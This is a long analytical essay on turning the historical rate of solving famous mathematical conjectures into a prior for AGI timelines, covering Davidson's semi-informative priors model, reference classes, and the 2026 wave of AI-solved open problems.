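For the Riemann hypothesis alone, the year was not especially surprising either. A constant rate gives each year the same 0.6% chance of a proof, so any year would have looked unlikely beforehand. The historical rate did not predict that so many other old problems would be solved within a few months of the proof.

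### Was the rate wrong, or did the solvers change?

If 100 conjectures each have a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, independently of one another, the probability of 32 solutions in six months is less than 1 in 10^50. The constant rate therefore failed completely as a forecast for 2026.

A defender of the historical rate could argue that it held only for human effort. People found nearly all the solutions used to calculate it, with a computer's help on a few, such as the four-colour theorem. A rate measured on one kind of solver need not apply to another, just as the average time for a letter to cross the Atlantic by ship was little help in predicting how long a telegram would take.

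This defence is partly right, but it would let anyone protect a failed rate by deciding afterwards that it never covered the case in which it failed. Nobody who published a rate had said it would stop applying if machines learned to do mathematics. Hisano and Sornette came closest, warning that a change in how mathematicians work would spoil the estimate. A forecaster in 2025 who relied on the rate also needed to estimate how likely it was that the solvers would change, which could not be done from the dates of old conjectures.

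The defence is also becoming impossible to test. Mathematicians now use the same models, so there may never again be a year of purely human effort to compare with the old record. The rate did fit the fixed lists until 2025, and it is compatible with djbinder's count up to that year.

The historical rate probably doesn't hold even per hour of effort, because the October release suggests that ChatGPT Pro got far more out of each hour than mathematicians did. If all 4,000 attempts took about three hours each, they used 12,000 hours of the model's thinking, or six years of work for a person working 2,000 hours a year. The failed attempts may have run longer, and an hour of computing is not the same as an hour of human thought. But Grossman counted 192,000 people who published mathematics in the 1990s, so AI added very little to the total hours of effort.

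That makes 2026 look more like the arrival of a new tool than an increase in effort. Ribet's theorem was a similar tool because it connected Fermat's Last Theorem to elliptic curves, but it helped with one famous problem, while the AI models helped with problems in nearly every field at once.

Roman Sauer's reaction in Proofs and Prompts suggests how AI can solve open problems. He describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from a distant part of mathematics. He had used it in a paper on curvature, and a colleague had extended that work in another paper. He then found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, could not be further apart. Most mathematicians have a few such tricks and apply them in the fields they know, but a model that has read the whole literature can try everyone's tricks on problems in any field.

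Some of the solutions also depend on others. OpenAI's release answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, and the proof relies on two other new results in the release. Four more of its papers cite the partial result on the zeta function. The 1 in 10^50 figure assumes the solutions were independent, so it greatly exaggerates how surprising the year was. It may be better to think of 2026 as one very unusual event with dozens of consequences. In that case the old data were of little use for predicting it, because nothing comparable had happened in the centuries they cover.

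Replacing 1 in 170 with the new rate and assuming it will stay constant would be a mistake. If 32% of the remaining top problems were solved every six months, the number still open would halve about every 11 months, and only about a tenth of those open in December 2026 would remain at the end of 2029. But the easier problems have presumably been solved first, which should slow progress, while better models should speed it up. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger.

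Tao argued in September that people are now mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource, and that such problems could become scarce. The number solved each year would then fall, even if the chance of solving each remaining problem stayed high.

The next test could use the more than 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model tried without producing a result that the company published. If OpenAI named them, they would form a fixed, dated list thirty times as long as the one on Manifold, with at least one failed attempt recorded for every problem.

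## How was the conjecture rate turned into a starting probability for AGI?

Davidson used the conjecture figure, 1 in 170, in 2021, five years before AI systems began solving famous problems in large numbers. He took it as one estimate of the probability that someone in 1956 should have assigned to AGI arriving in the first year of research. Adjusted for 64 years without AGI, that estimate gives a 6.4% chance of AGI between the start of 2021 and the end of 2036. Two other reasonable ways of using the same data give 8.1% and 9.0%.

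### A trial every year

Davidson's model counts each calendar year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors*, a guide to the model from a research group that studies AI trends, explains that every trial has the same unknown probability p of success. Davidson therefore uses a probability distribution over the possible values of p. Each year without AGI makes the higher values less likely, which lowers the average value of p.

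The best-known version of this method is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace's rule starts by treating every chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the first trial has a 50% chance of success. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI by the end of 2020. If each year counts as a trial, the chance of AGI is 1 in 66 for 2021 and 20% for the 16 years from 2021 through 2036.

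Davidson rejected this 20% because the rule starts with too high a probability. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. People already knew before work on AI began that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. Accounting for the years of failure since then corrects only part of the mistake. The early predictions also depend on the arbitrary length of a trial. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the chance of AGI within the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

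He replaced the 50% with a number the forecaster can choose. The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year of research. If the forecaster bases this probability on how long similar projects took, the length of a trial no longer matters, because a one-month trial gets a smaller chance than a one-year trial.

The forecaster also has to choose the number of virtual successes, v, which controls how far each failure lowers the estimate. The name comes from pretending that we had watched some trials before 1956. If v of them succeeded out of v × N, the success rate was 1/N. After n real failures, we have seen v successes in v × N + n trials, so

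chance of success in the next year = v / (v × N + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

With N = 170 and the 64 failures up to 2020, one virtual success gives a 1 in 234 chance for 2021. With ten virtual successes, the imaginary record is 1,700 trials long, so another 64 failures barely change the estimate and the chance stays close to 1 in 170, at 1 in 176. With half a success (the formula also works for fractions), the chance drops to 1 in 298.

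Davidson prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, mainly because values far outside that range make the estimate respond oddly to failure. Suppose someone starts with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100. With 0.1 virtual successes, 50 years of failure would cut the estimate to 1 in 600, although a 50-year wait is unremarkable when the yearly chance is 1 in 100. With 10, a century of failure would cut it only to 1 in 110. With 1, the estimate would fall to 1 in 150 after 50 years and 1 in 200 after a century, which he finds the most reasonable. He uses 1 for most of his results.

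### Four guides to the first-trial probability

The choice of N affects the forecast more than any other input, and Davidson considers all his arguments for choosing it fairly weak. He drew on four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he considers it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
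| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson ranks Bergal's conjecture figure last, despite its better data, because he doubts that solving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

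For the class he ranks first, he lists 11 major successes in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out the fields that failed, much as Arbesman and Courtland's 18 solved problems left out the open ones, so he cautiously estimates a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 rather than the figure of about 1 in 76 that the median would suggest. That gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century of the start.

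Davidson gets the limit of 1/130 by assuming that history contains two developments on the scale of AGI. This gives a limit because, in any given year, AGI in particular must be less likely than a development of that size of any kind. Davidson also assumes that such developments are more likely in years with more technological progress, so the millennia before modern times, when technology progressed slowly, have little effect on the estimate.

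A starting probability can be checked against the technologies of 2020 to see if it is too high. If scientists were working on ten transformative technologies, each with the same prospects as AGI, the method should not imply that several will arrive at once. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 of the ten to arrive within a decade, or fewer than 0.25 on the stricter assumption. The conjecture-based first-trial probability of 1 in 170, followed by 64 years of failure, gives each technology a 4.1% chance over the decade. That makes 0.41 expected arrivals among the ten, which is within the looser limit but above the stricter one.

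Davidson combined the four classes by judgement rather than with a formula. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a best guess of about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### From 1 in 170 to 6.4%

With one virtual success, a short formula gives the chance of AGI over several years. The chance of failing next year is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance of failing again the year after is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When we multiply these fractions for m years, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of at least one success is therefore

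chance of success within m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

From the end of 2020 to the end of 2036, n is 64 and m is 16, so the chance is 16/(N + 79).

| First-trial probability | Chance for 2021 | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1 in 164 | 8.9% |
| 1/170 (conjectures) | 1 in 234 | 6.4% |
| 1/300 (best guess) | 1 in 364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |

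The 64 years of failure matter less than one might expect. If AI research had begun in 2021 with a first-trial probability of 1/170, the chance of AGI within 16 years would be 8.6%, and the failures lower that by only about a quarter. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, they lower it from 1.6% to 1.5%. Davidson concludes that long failure is a poor reason to be very sceptical about AGI by 2036. In this model, anyone who gives it a 1% or 2% chance must have expected, before work began, that the problem would take centuries.

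His published forecast for 2036 is 8%, higher than the 4.2% from calendar years alone, because he also defined trials by percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers and in the computing power used to develop AI. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials would take place by 2036, and his central estimates rose to 8% and 15% respectively. The final forecast is a weighted mixture that also gives a 10% starting weight to AGI being impossible.

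### Why the same data can give 8% or 9%

Davidson matched the model to the conjecture data only for the first year. With a first-trial probability of 1/N and one virtual success, the model's median wait is N − 1 years, so 1/170 implies a median of 169 years. But Bergal fitted a half-life of 117 years to the conjectures. The model's median is longer because its yearly chance of success falls with every failure, whereas her fitted curve assumes a constant chance.

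A forecaster could match the median instead. Setting N − 1 to 117 gives a first-trial probability of 1/118 and a 16/197, or 8.1%, chance of AGI by 2036. Another option is to treat 1 in 170 as a known constant and never lower it, which gives

1 − (169/170)^16 = 9.0%

In Davidson's model this is what happens as the number of virtual successes grows without limit.

| What the forecaster matches | First-trial probability | Median wait | Still without success after 300 years | Chance for 2021 | AGI by 2036 |
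|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1/170 | 169 years | 36% | 1 in 234 | 6.4% |
| Median | 1/118 | 117 years | 28% | 1 in 182 | 8.1% |
| Chance in every year | 1/170 | 117 years | 17% | 1 in 170 | 9.0% |

The conversions differ in how much they assume problems vary in difficulty. A constant yearly chance of 1 in 170 assumes that every problem is equally hard, so years of failure don't change the estimate. Using one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/170 assumes a very wide spread, with a 10% probability that the true yearly chance is above 1 in 74 and a 10% probability that it is below 1 in 1,600. If AGI could fall anywhere in that spread, 64 years of failure are a reason to think it is one of the harder problems.

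Matching the median is closer to how Davidson handles his other evidence, where he usually picks N to give a sensible chance of success over several decades. In an invented example about hard computer science problems, he supposes that people solve 25% of them within 20 years and calculates a first-trial probability of 1/61. For conjectures, the result of this method depends on the period chosen. At the constant rate, mathematicians would solve 26% of conjectures within 50 years, which gives a first-trial probability of about 1/147, and 45% within a century, which gives about 1/125.

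If AGI were just another conjecture on the list, however, 9.0% would be the best answer. A survival curve already shows how often problems that have been open for 64 years are solved in the next 16. It also reflects any increase in the share of hard problems among those left, so lowering the chance again for 64 years of failure would count the same evidence twice. In Bergal's fitted curve, the yearly chance of a solution is the same at age 64 as at the start.

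The case for a lower number is that AGI may not belong on the list. Davidson uses few virtual successes because AGI might belong to any of several classes of problem that differ in difficulty, and he would use more if it clearly belonged to one class of similar problems. He also objects to assuming a constant chance, since after 10,000 years of failed effort nobody should be as hopeful about the next year as they were at the start. A forecaster who wants to know what the conjecture data imply by themselves should use 9.0%, which takes the comparison with conjectures literally. One who wants a single input for a broader forecast has good reason to use a lower number, such as 6.4%, to allow for the comparison being wrong.

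### Leaving conjectures out

The choice among these conversions hardly affects Davidson's forecast, because conjectures have little influence on it. He gave them no numerical weight, but suppose a forecaster in 1956 had put 25% of the weight on 1/170 and 75% on 1/300. The failure to develop AGI by 2020 would have counted slightly more against the higher estimate, reducing its weight to about 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 4.7%. If the starting weight on 1/170 were 10%, the chance would be 4.4%. Without conjectures, it would be 4.2%.

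Better data on conjectures would not change the forecast much either. The usable fixed lists gave yearly chances from about 0.4% to 2.4%. If conjectures were the only guide to AGI, these first-trial probabilities would imply a 4.9% to 13% chance of AGI by 2036. But even the highest rate, with a starting weight of 10%, would raise the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.7%. The other reference classes matter more because they allow first-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100, which give forecasts from 1.5% to 8.9%.

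### When was the first trial?

The time a conjecture has been unsolved is measured from the day somebody posed it, but AGI has no such starting date. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's guide as posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that there is no clear-cut first trial.

Davidson tested several starting dates, including around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, 1945, when the first digital computer was built, and around 1650, when philosophers tried to turn reasoning into a system of symbols. With a first-trial probability of 1/170, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.8% for a start in 2000, 6.4% for 1956, 6.2% for 1945 and 2.9% for 1650.

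Davidson argues that a year in the Bronze Age should count for less than a year in the 1990s. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then equally would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the millennia before 1956 count as between 139 and 220 trials, and the chance is between 3.4% and 4.1%.

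An earlier starting date with a higher first-trial probability can also give the same estimates as a later date with a lower one. With one virtual success, the formula depends only on the sum N + n. Someone who began in 1892 with a first-trial probability of 1/106 would have reached 1/170 by 1956, and would agree with Davidson's conjecture estimate in every year after that. A forecaster therefore has to choose a first-trial probability that suits the starting date, but does not have to find a single correct date. A rate measured from the day a conjecture was posed fits a 1956 start only if that year's Dartmouth workshop was equivalent to posing the problem.

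The model also makes AGI more likely in the first year of research than in any later one, even though AGI was less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, when researchers had some earlier work to build on. Davidson therefore built versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He adjusted them to keep the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%, the same as with a single achievement and a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance by 2036 then rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because these versions give the early decades very little probability and leave more for the later ones.

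Davidson's forecast leaves out how many of the achievements are already complete, and knowing this would change the result. In another calculation, he supposes that three independent achievements are each still incomplete after 64 years of effort, and applies Laplace's rule to each. This gives AGI a 0.8% chance by 2036, compared with 20% if only one achievement remains.

Another LessWrong commenter answered the objection by pointing to these extensions and to Davidson's argument that the forecast depends mostly on the choice of reference classes and first-trial probability. Davidson expects that other reasonable models with similar inputs would change the chance by less than a factor of two, though he calls his argument for this inconclusive. That change would be small compared with the sixfold gap between the forecasts for 1/1000 and 1/100.

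### Which other projects belong in the comparison?

The economist Robin Hanson, one of the academics who reviewed the study, opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) with the complaint that readers of mathematical papers that fall short of the ideal have to dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. In Davidson's forecast, the most important assumptions to find are about reference classes, because the formulas cannot show whether AGI belongs with successful technologies, conjectures or something else.

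Reviewers suggested very different classes to Davidson, including hard business problems. Another was ancient and extremely hard ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved only the last, so this class would probably give a much lower first-trial probability than conjectures do. Davidson accepts that the choice is subjective. He says he picked his four classes because he could get a usable number from each, not because they were the most relevant, and that he tried to include classes that could push the estimate in either direction.

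A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum post introducing the study, listed mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasting more than ten years ahead as technologies that might share AGI's reference classes. If they do, each should get a starting probability similar to AGI's.

Davidson agrees in principle that a method shouldn't be trusted for AGI if it gives absurd results elsewhere, so he included the check on the technologies of 2020. For stranger goals, such as finding the philosopher's stone, he would use an earlier starting date, a lower first-trial probability and a higher chance that the goal is impossible, since no serious scientific field is pursuing it. He concluded that first-trial probabilities above 1/100 might predict too many breakthroughs overall, but found no good argument against lower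 ones, which include the conjecture figure of 1/170.

### What the rule gives for 2027

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures. Starting from the conjecture figure, the chance for 2027 is then

1 / (170 + 70) = 1 in 240, or about 0.4%

The estimate was 1 in 234 for 2021, and it has fallen slightly over six years in which AI went from writing passable paragraphs to helping solve dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics. That progress could not have raised the estimate, because the model accounts only for whether AGI exists.

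Davidson acknowledged this limitation, and in 2021 he expected it to make the near-term numbers too high. The AI systems of the time were far from matching people at most tasks, so he suggested that readers who could rule out AGI for a few years should count those years as failures in advance. Doing so up to 2025 lowered his overall forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. He also advised readers to raise their estimates in response to evidence that AGI was more likely, such as surveys of AI experts, according to how much they trusted it.

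Forecasters who use evidence about AI itself now give far higher probabilities. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. This milestone differs slightly from Davidson's AGI, but the probability is roughly 80 to 160 times the 0.4% that his rule gives for 2027 when its starting probability is based on conjectures.

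## Is solving a conjecture a good comparison for building AGI?

The main reason for comparing AGI to a conjecture is that both seem to depend on somebody having the right idea. On this view, AGI doesn't exist yet because nobody has worked out how to build it. People come up with hard ideas at some typical rate, and the dates of famous conjectures are a good record of that rate. A forecaster can therefore start by assuming that the idea for AGI has the same chance of turning up each year, about 1 in 170.

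Bergal offered the comparison only "to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI are similar to math problems". Davidson, who used her figure, was more sceptical: "I doubt that resolving a mathematical conjecture is similar to developing AGI."

Building AGI could differ from solving a conjecture in several ways. Some would make AGI arrive later than the conjecture rate implies, and others would make it arrive sooner.

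### Is AGI waiting for an idea?

The lack of an idea has sometimes delayed progress in AI. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) relays AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already recognized attention, the transformer's central mechanism, as a way to speed up training and connect distant parts of a text.

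In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, Roberts suggests that new ideas and designs may become more important again relative to scaling, which means using more computing power and data.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that ideas alone will be enough. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that, in the next three years, better AI will produce something like ten years of progress in six months from a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data.

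*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives some evidence that data has contributed more than model design to progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the public training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text.

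Finding a better filter isn't much like proving Fermat's Last Theorem, because researchers can try many filters and keep whichever works best. If AGI needs hundreds of improvements like this, how long famous conjectures stay unsolved is a poor guide to when it will arrive.

In one model Davidson tried, AGI depends on computing power alone. AGI is unlikely until developers can afford roughly the computing needed to run a human brain, and very likely once they can afford as much as evolution used to produce one, which is about 10²⁰ times as much. Davidson sets aside a 20% chance that even the larger amount is not enough and spreads the other 80% evenly over the 20 tenfold increases in between, so each has a 4% chance of producing AGI.

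In the computing model, each failure raises the chance of success on the next attempt, whereas in the conjecture model each failure lowers it. After ten tenfold increases in computing without AGI, the chance that the next one produces it has risen from 4% to 6.7%, because fewer increases remain in which AGI could arrive. The computing model gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if developers are by then spending $100 million on computing for their largest system, and 29% if they are spending $100 billion. The conjecture model gives 6.4%.

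Some famous conjectures needed both ideas and computing power. The Kepler conjecture dates from 1611. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth showed that a finite but enormous calculation could settle it, and Thomas Hales completed such a calculation by computer in 1998. The 387-year wait shown in a table of conjectures therefore combines 342 years without a way to turn the problem into a calculation and 45 years spent making the calculation manageable and carrying it out. Appel and Haken likewise reduced the four-colour theorem to a finite list of cases, but they needed a computer to check them all.

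Once a problem has reached this stage, there are better ways to forecast its solution than assuming a constant yearly chance. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that to predict the year a problem will be solved, some number theorists work out when computers will be fast enough. He says these predictions are reasonably accurate. If AGI is now where the Kepler conjecture was in 1953, a forecaster should look at the price of computing power.

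Ideas and computing power can also replace each other to some extent. Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. Noam Elkies found a counterexample in 1988 with what Litt calls a very clever computer search. His method made the search feasible without waiting for faster computers.

Even in pure mathematics, the dates when conjectures are solved may be a poor record of when new ideas appear. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem of his that was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a framework to express it. He later used one of the definitions to settle a classical conjecture in his field, and that result made his reputation. A list of conjectures would include only the later result, although Bessis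 considers the earlier work much better mathematics.

The records also leave out the time before anyone could state the problem. For example, nobody could make a conjecture about elliptic curves before someone had thought of elliptic curves. If AGI still needs a concept that nobody has thought of, the wait for AGI includes a stage that the conjecture data don't measure, and 1 in 170 is too high.

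### One breakthrough or many?

Davidson points out that to forecast the chance of having a unified theory of physics, a person on Mars and a building over a kilometre tall, all by 2036, you would estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. AGI may be like this, because by definition it has to cover driving, teaching, consulting and nearly everything else people do with their minds. It may also need several separate technical advances, such as better memory and better planning.

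On the other hand, there may be several ways to build AGI, and only one has to work. It might be a new learning method, a much larger version of an existing one, or a detailed software copy of a brain.

These possibilities have opposite effects. Suppose each breakthrough behaves like one of Bergal's conjectures, with a constant yearly chance and a half-life of 117 years, and that the breakthroughs are independent. With k breakthroughs under way at once, the chances after t years are

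all k achieved = (1 − 0.5^(t/117))^k

at least one achieved = 1 − 0.5^(k × t/117)

The table shows how long it takes for the chance of success to reach 50%.

| Breakthroughs | All needed, in parallel | All needed, one after another | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 years | 117 years | 117 years |
| 3 | 266 years | 451 years | 39 years |
| 10 | 456 years | 1,632 years | 12 years |

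So the same conjecture data are compatible with a typical wait of 12 years or of 1,600, depending on how the breakthroughs that lead to AGI combine. The effects can also offset each other. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, worked on in parallel, with three independent routes to each, the typical wait is 89 years, shorter than for a single conjecture.

Davidson modelled AGI as a set of required achievements and left alternative routes to AGI for future work. He also assumed the achievements were independent, so that finding one easy is no evidence about how hard the next will be. He calls this assumption fairly unrealistic.

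The history of AI since then suggests that the pieces are closely connected. Patel notes that researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and that it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers first developed them on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models also proved useful elsewhere. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a single model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a machine-checkable form in 30 hours, solved two open problems in black-hole physics and designed three working electronic devices.

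In *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his study, Davidson considers whether AGI might instead consist of thousands of specialized systems, each for a narrow task. He thought it plausible that building all of them would take more than a century. That was a reasonable worry in 2021, but it is less convincing now that one system can do so many different things. A general system could still leave many tasks that each need separate work, though.

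### How hard are people trying?

The time a conjecture stays unsolved includes any years when nobody was working on it, but in Davidson's model of AGI, a year counts as an attempt only if it included a sustained research effort.

Some conjectures get very little attention. Litt counts a conjecture as "mildly interesting" if somebody has stated it in print and, he hopes, somebody has spent at least a few hours thinking about it. Patel recalls that when AI systems began solving Erdős problems in early 2026, one explanation was that perhaps no human had tried those particular problems. Famous conjectures surely get more attention, but even they can go decades without a serious attempt.

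This makes the conjecture rate too low for a field that people work on continuously. If somebody seriously attempts a typical famous conjecture in only one year out of five, a chance of 1 in 170 per calendar year becomes 1 in 34 per year of real work. Using 1 in 34 as Davidson's first-trial probability gives a 14% chance of AGI by 2036, more than double the 6.4% from 1 in 170. The figure of one in five is only an illustration, because nobody has recorded how often people attempt each conjecture.

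AI research has also been growing unusually fast. DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, spent about $483 million on its staff in 2018, twice as much as the year before. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 is for two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Davidson's way of allowing for growth is to count each 1% increase in the total work ever done on AI as one attempt. He prefers percentages because nobody knows even the rough size of the task. If AGI could take ten thousand researcher-years or ten million, an extra hundred means a lot at the beginning and almost nothing later on. When the total grows at a rate g, the number of attempts in a year is

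attempts per year = ln(1 + g) / ln(1.01)

Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036, which gives about 10.5 attempts a year. Brunson and colleagues estimated that the number of mathematicians grows by about 4% a year, which gives 3.9 attempts. On those figures, one year of AI research counts as about 2.7 years of work on conjectures.

The extra effort going into AI research makes success more likely each year, but it also makes the lack of success so far more discouraging. If AI research had always grown by 11% a year, the 64 years of failure up to 2020 would count as about 170 years. When both effects are included, the conjecture figure gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2036.

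That is probably an overestimate, because much of the money spent on AI goes to serving customers rather than research. The correction is still probably in the right direction, since it is hard to think of a conjecture that has attracted anything like this much effort.

### How will anyone know it has arrived?

The search for a proof of a conjecture can end with a counterexample or a proof of undecidability, but no equivalent result would end attempts to build AGI. If AGI is impossible, researchers will probably keep trying and failing to build it.

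The conjecture rate includes counterexamples, which would not count as success for AGI. djbinder found that a quarter of recent human results were counterexamples. If the same share holds for the resolutions of Bergal's conjectures, the yearly chance of a proof is about 1 in 227.

A good reason not to apply this correction in full is that we already have an example of general intelligence, the human brain. Before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians had nothing comparable and knew only that the theorem held for a long list of exponents. Davidson calls the brain "an existence proof of a generally intelligent system", though he adds that intelligence might still be impossible without biology. The brain also doesn't show that a machine could do the same work as cheaply as a person, which his definition of AGI requires.

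He starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. With the conjecture figure, 64 years of failure would raise that to about 13%. Allowing for this would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.4% to 5.6%, so this difference between the two kinds of problem has a fairly small effect on the forecast.

A larger difficulty is that people are less likely to agree on when AGI has arrived than on when a conjecture has been solved. Software can check a proof, and once it has, hardly anyone disputes that the problem is settled. AGI has to do "virtually any" cognitive task, and people will disagree about how many exceptions "virtually" allows. One careful observer could declare that AGI had arrived several years before another did, a gap that matters far more for a forecast about the next ten years than for a process with a half-life of 117 years.

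AI companies also sell each improvement and spend much of the money on the next one, whereas nobody could sell Kummer's partial proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to pay for more mathematicians. If AI companies keep doing this, the chance of reaching AGI each year should rise as AI gets closer to it. Under a constant rate, that chance would stay the same however close AI got.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult, and very hard to make one see and move about as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that our senses and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so we use them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved much more recently, and we find it hard because we aren't very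 good at it.

The same mismatch appears in office work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had been paid to do, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice as high as the next-best models in its comparison. Later that month someone else at Anthropic announced the proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. Patel says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but "can't be my video editor".

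OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the open problems it tried, so these results don't show that AI succeeds more often at open problems than at freelance work. The difference is that professionals had completed all the freelance projects, while mathematicians had solved none of the open problems.

A task's difficulty for people is therefore a bad guide to its difficulty for machines, which weakens the case for treating famous proofs as a sign that AGI is close. AGI must be able to do nearly everything, so its arrival depends on whichever abilities machines gain last. These may be ones that people find easy and would never think to list as open problems.

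The gap is closing quickly, though. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, but agents became much better at ordinary work within 13 months.

Moravec's paradox is a weaker objection to the original comparison. Bergal and Davidson wanted to know how long people take to solve hard intellectual problems, and until recently people did all the research in both AI and mathematics. Folding laundry is easy for people, but building a machine that can do it could be as hard for an engineer as proving a theorem is for a mathematician. The paradox becomes relevant once AI starts doing the research, because it then matters which tasks are hard for machines.

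### When AI does the research

If AI can speed up both mathematics and AI research, the time to solve a conjecture and the time to build AGI are no longer independent. AI has already increased the rate of solutions to famous problems about a hundredfold. Patel argues that it will speed up AI research next. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

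In mathematics, AI turned out to be good at solving well-defined problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. He argues that this ability is more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and settling many conjectures contributes only partly to that, so they might dismiss such work as grinding through random conjectures. The same kind of work would be enormously valuable to AI companies, which mainly want their models to train more efficiently and perform better, and can use a trick without knowing why it works.

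There are signs that this has begun. Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February.

Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or discover new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. That is a good answer if AI research consists mostly of well-defined problems, but Ord's objection still stands if the research also needs new concepts of the kind Bessis describes.

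Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on the social network X, argues that most of the work of making AGI is deciding what to measure. Before a system can improve its score on some task, somebody has to turn a vague goal into a score that the system can't raise by cheating. Patel answers that good measures already exist, including how accurately a model predicts text it did not see in training, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

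Text prediction is a precise measure, but predicting text well is not the same as doing a job well. The relativity test is closer to what people mean by intelligence, but it would be expensive, since each new idea would require training a separate model from scratch on books written before it.

That expense is, I think, the weakest point in the analogy with mathematics.

Proofs are easy to check. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that software checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, even though the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. A model can make thousands of attempts at a theorem, and software can reject the bad ones with almost no effort.

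Researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea about AI, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. Patel's study of data and model designs used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing power to answer one question. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average solution to an open mathematics problem in OpenAI's October release cost $100 to $1,000. On those rough figures, Patel's experiment cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as one of those solutions.

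Some ideas take even longer to judge. In June 2026, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how confirming the value of a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

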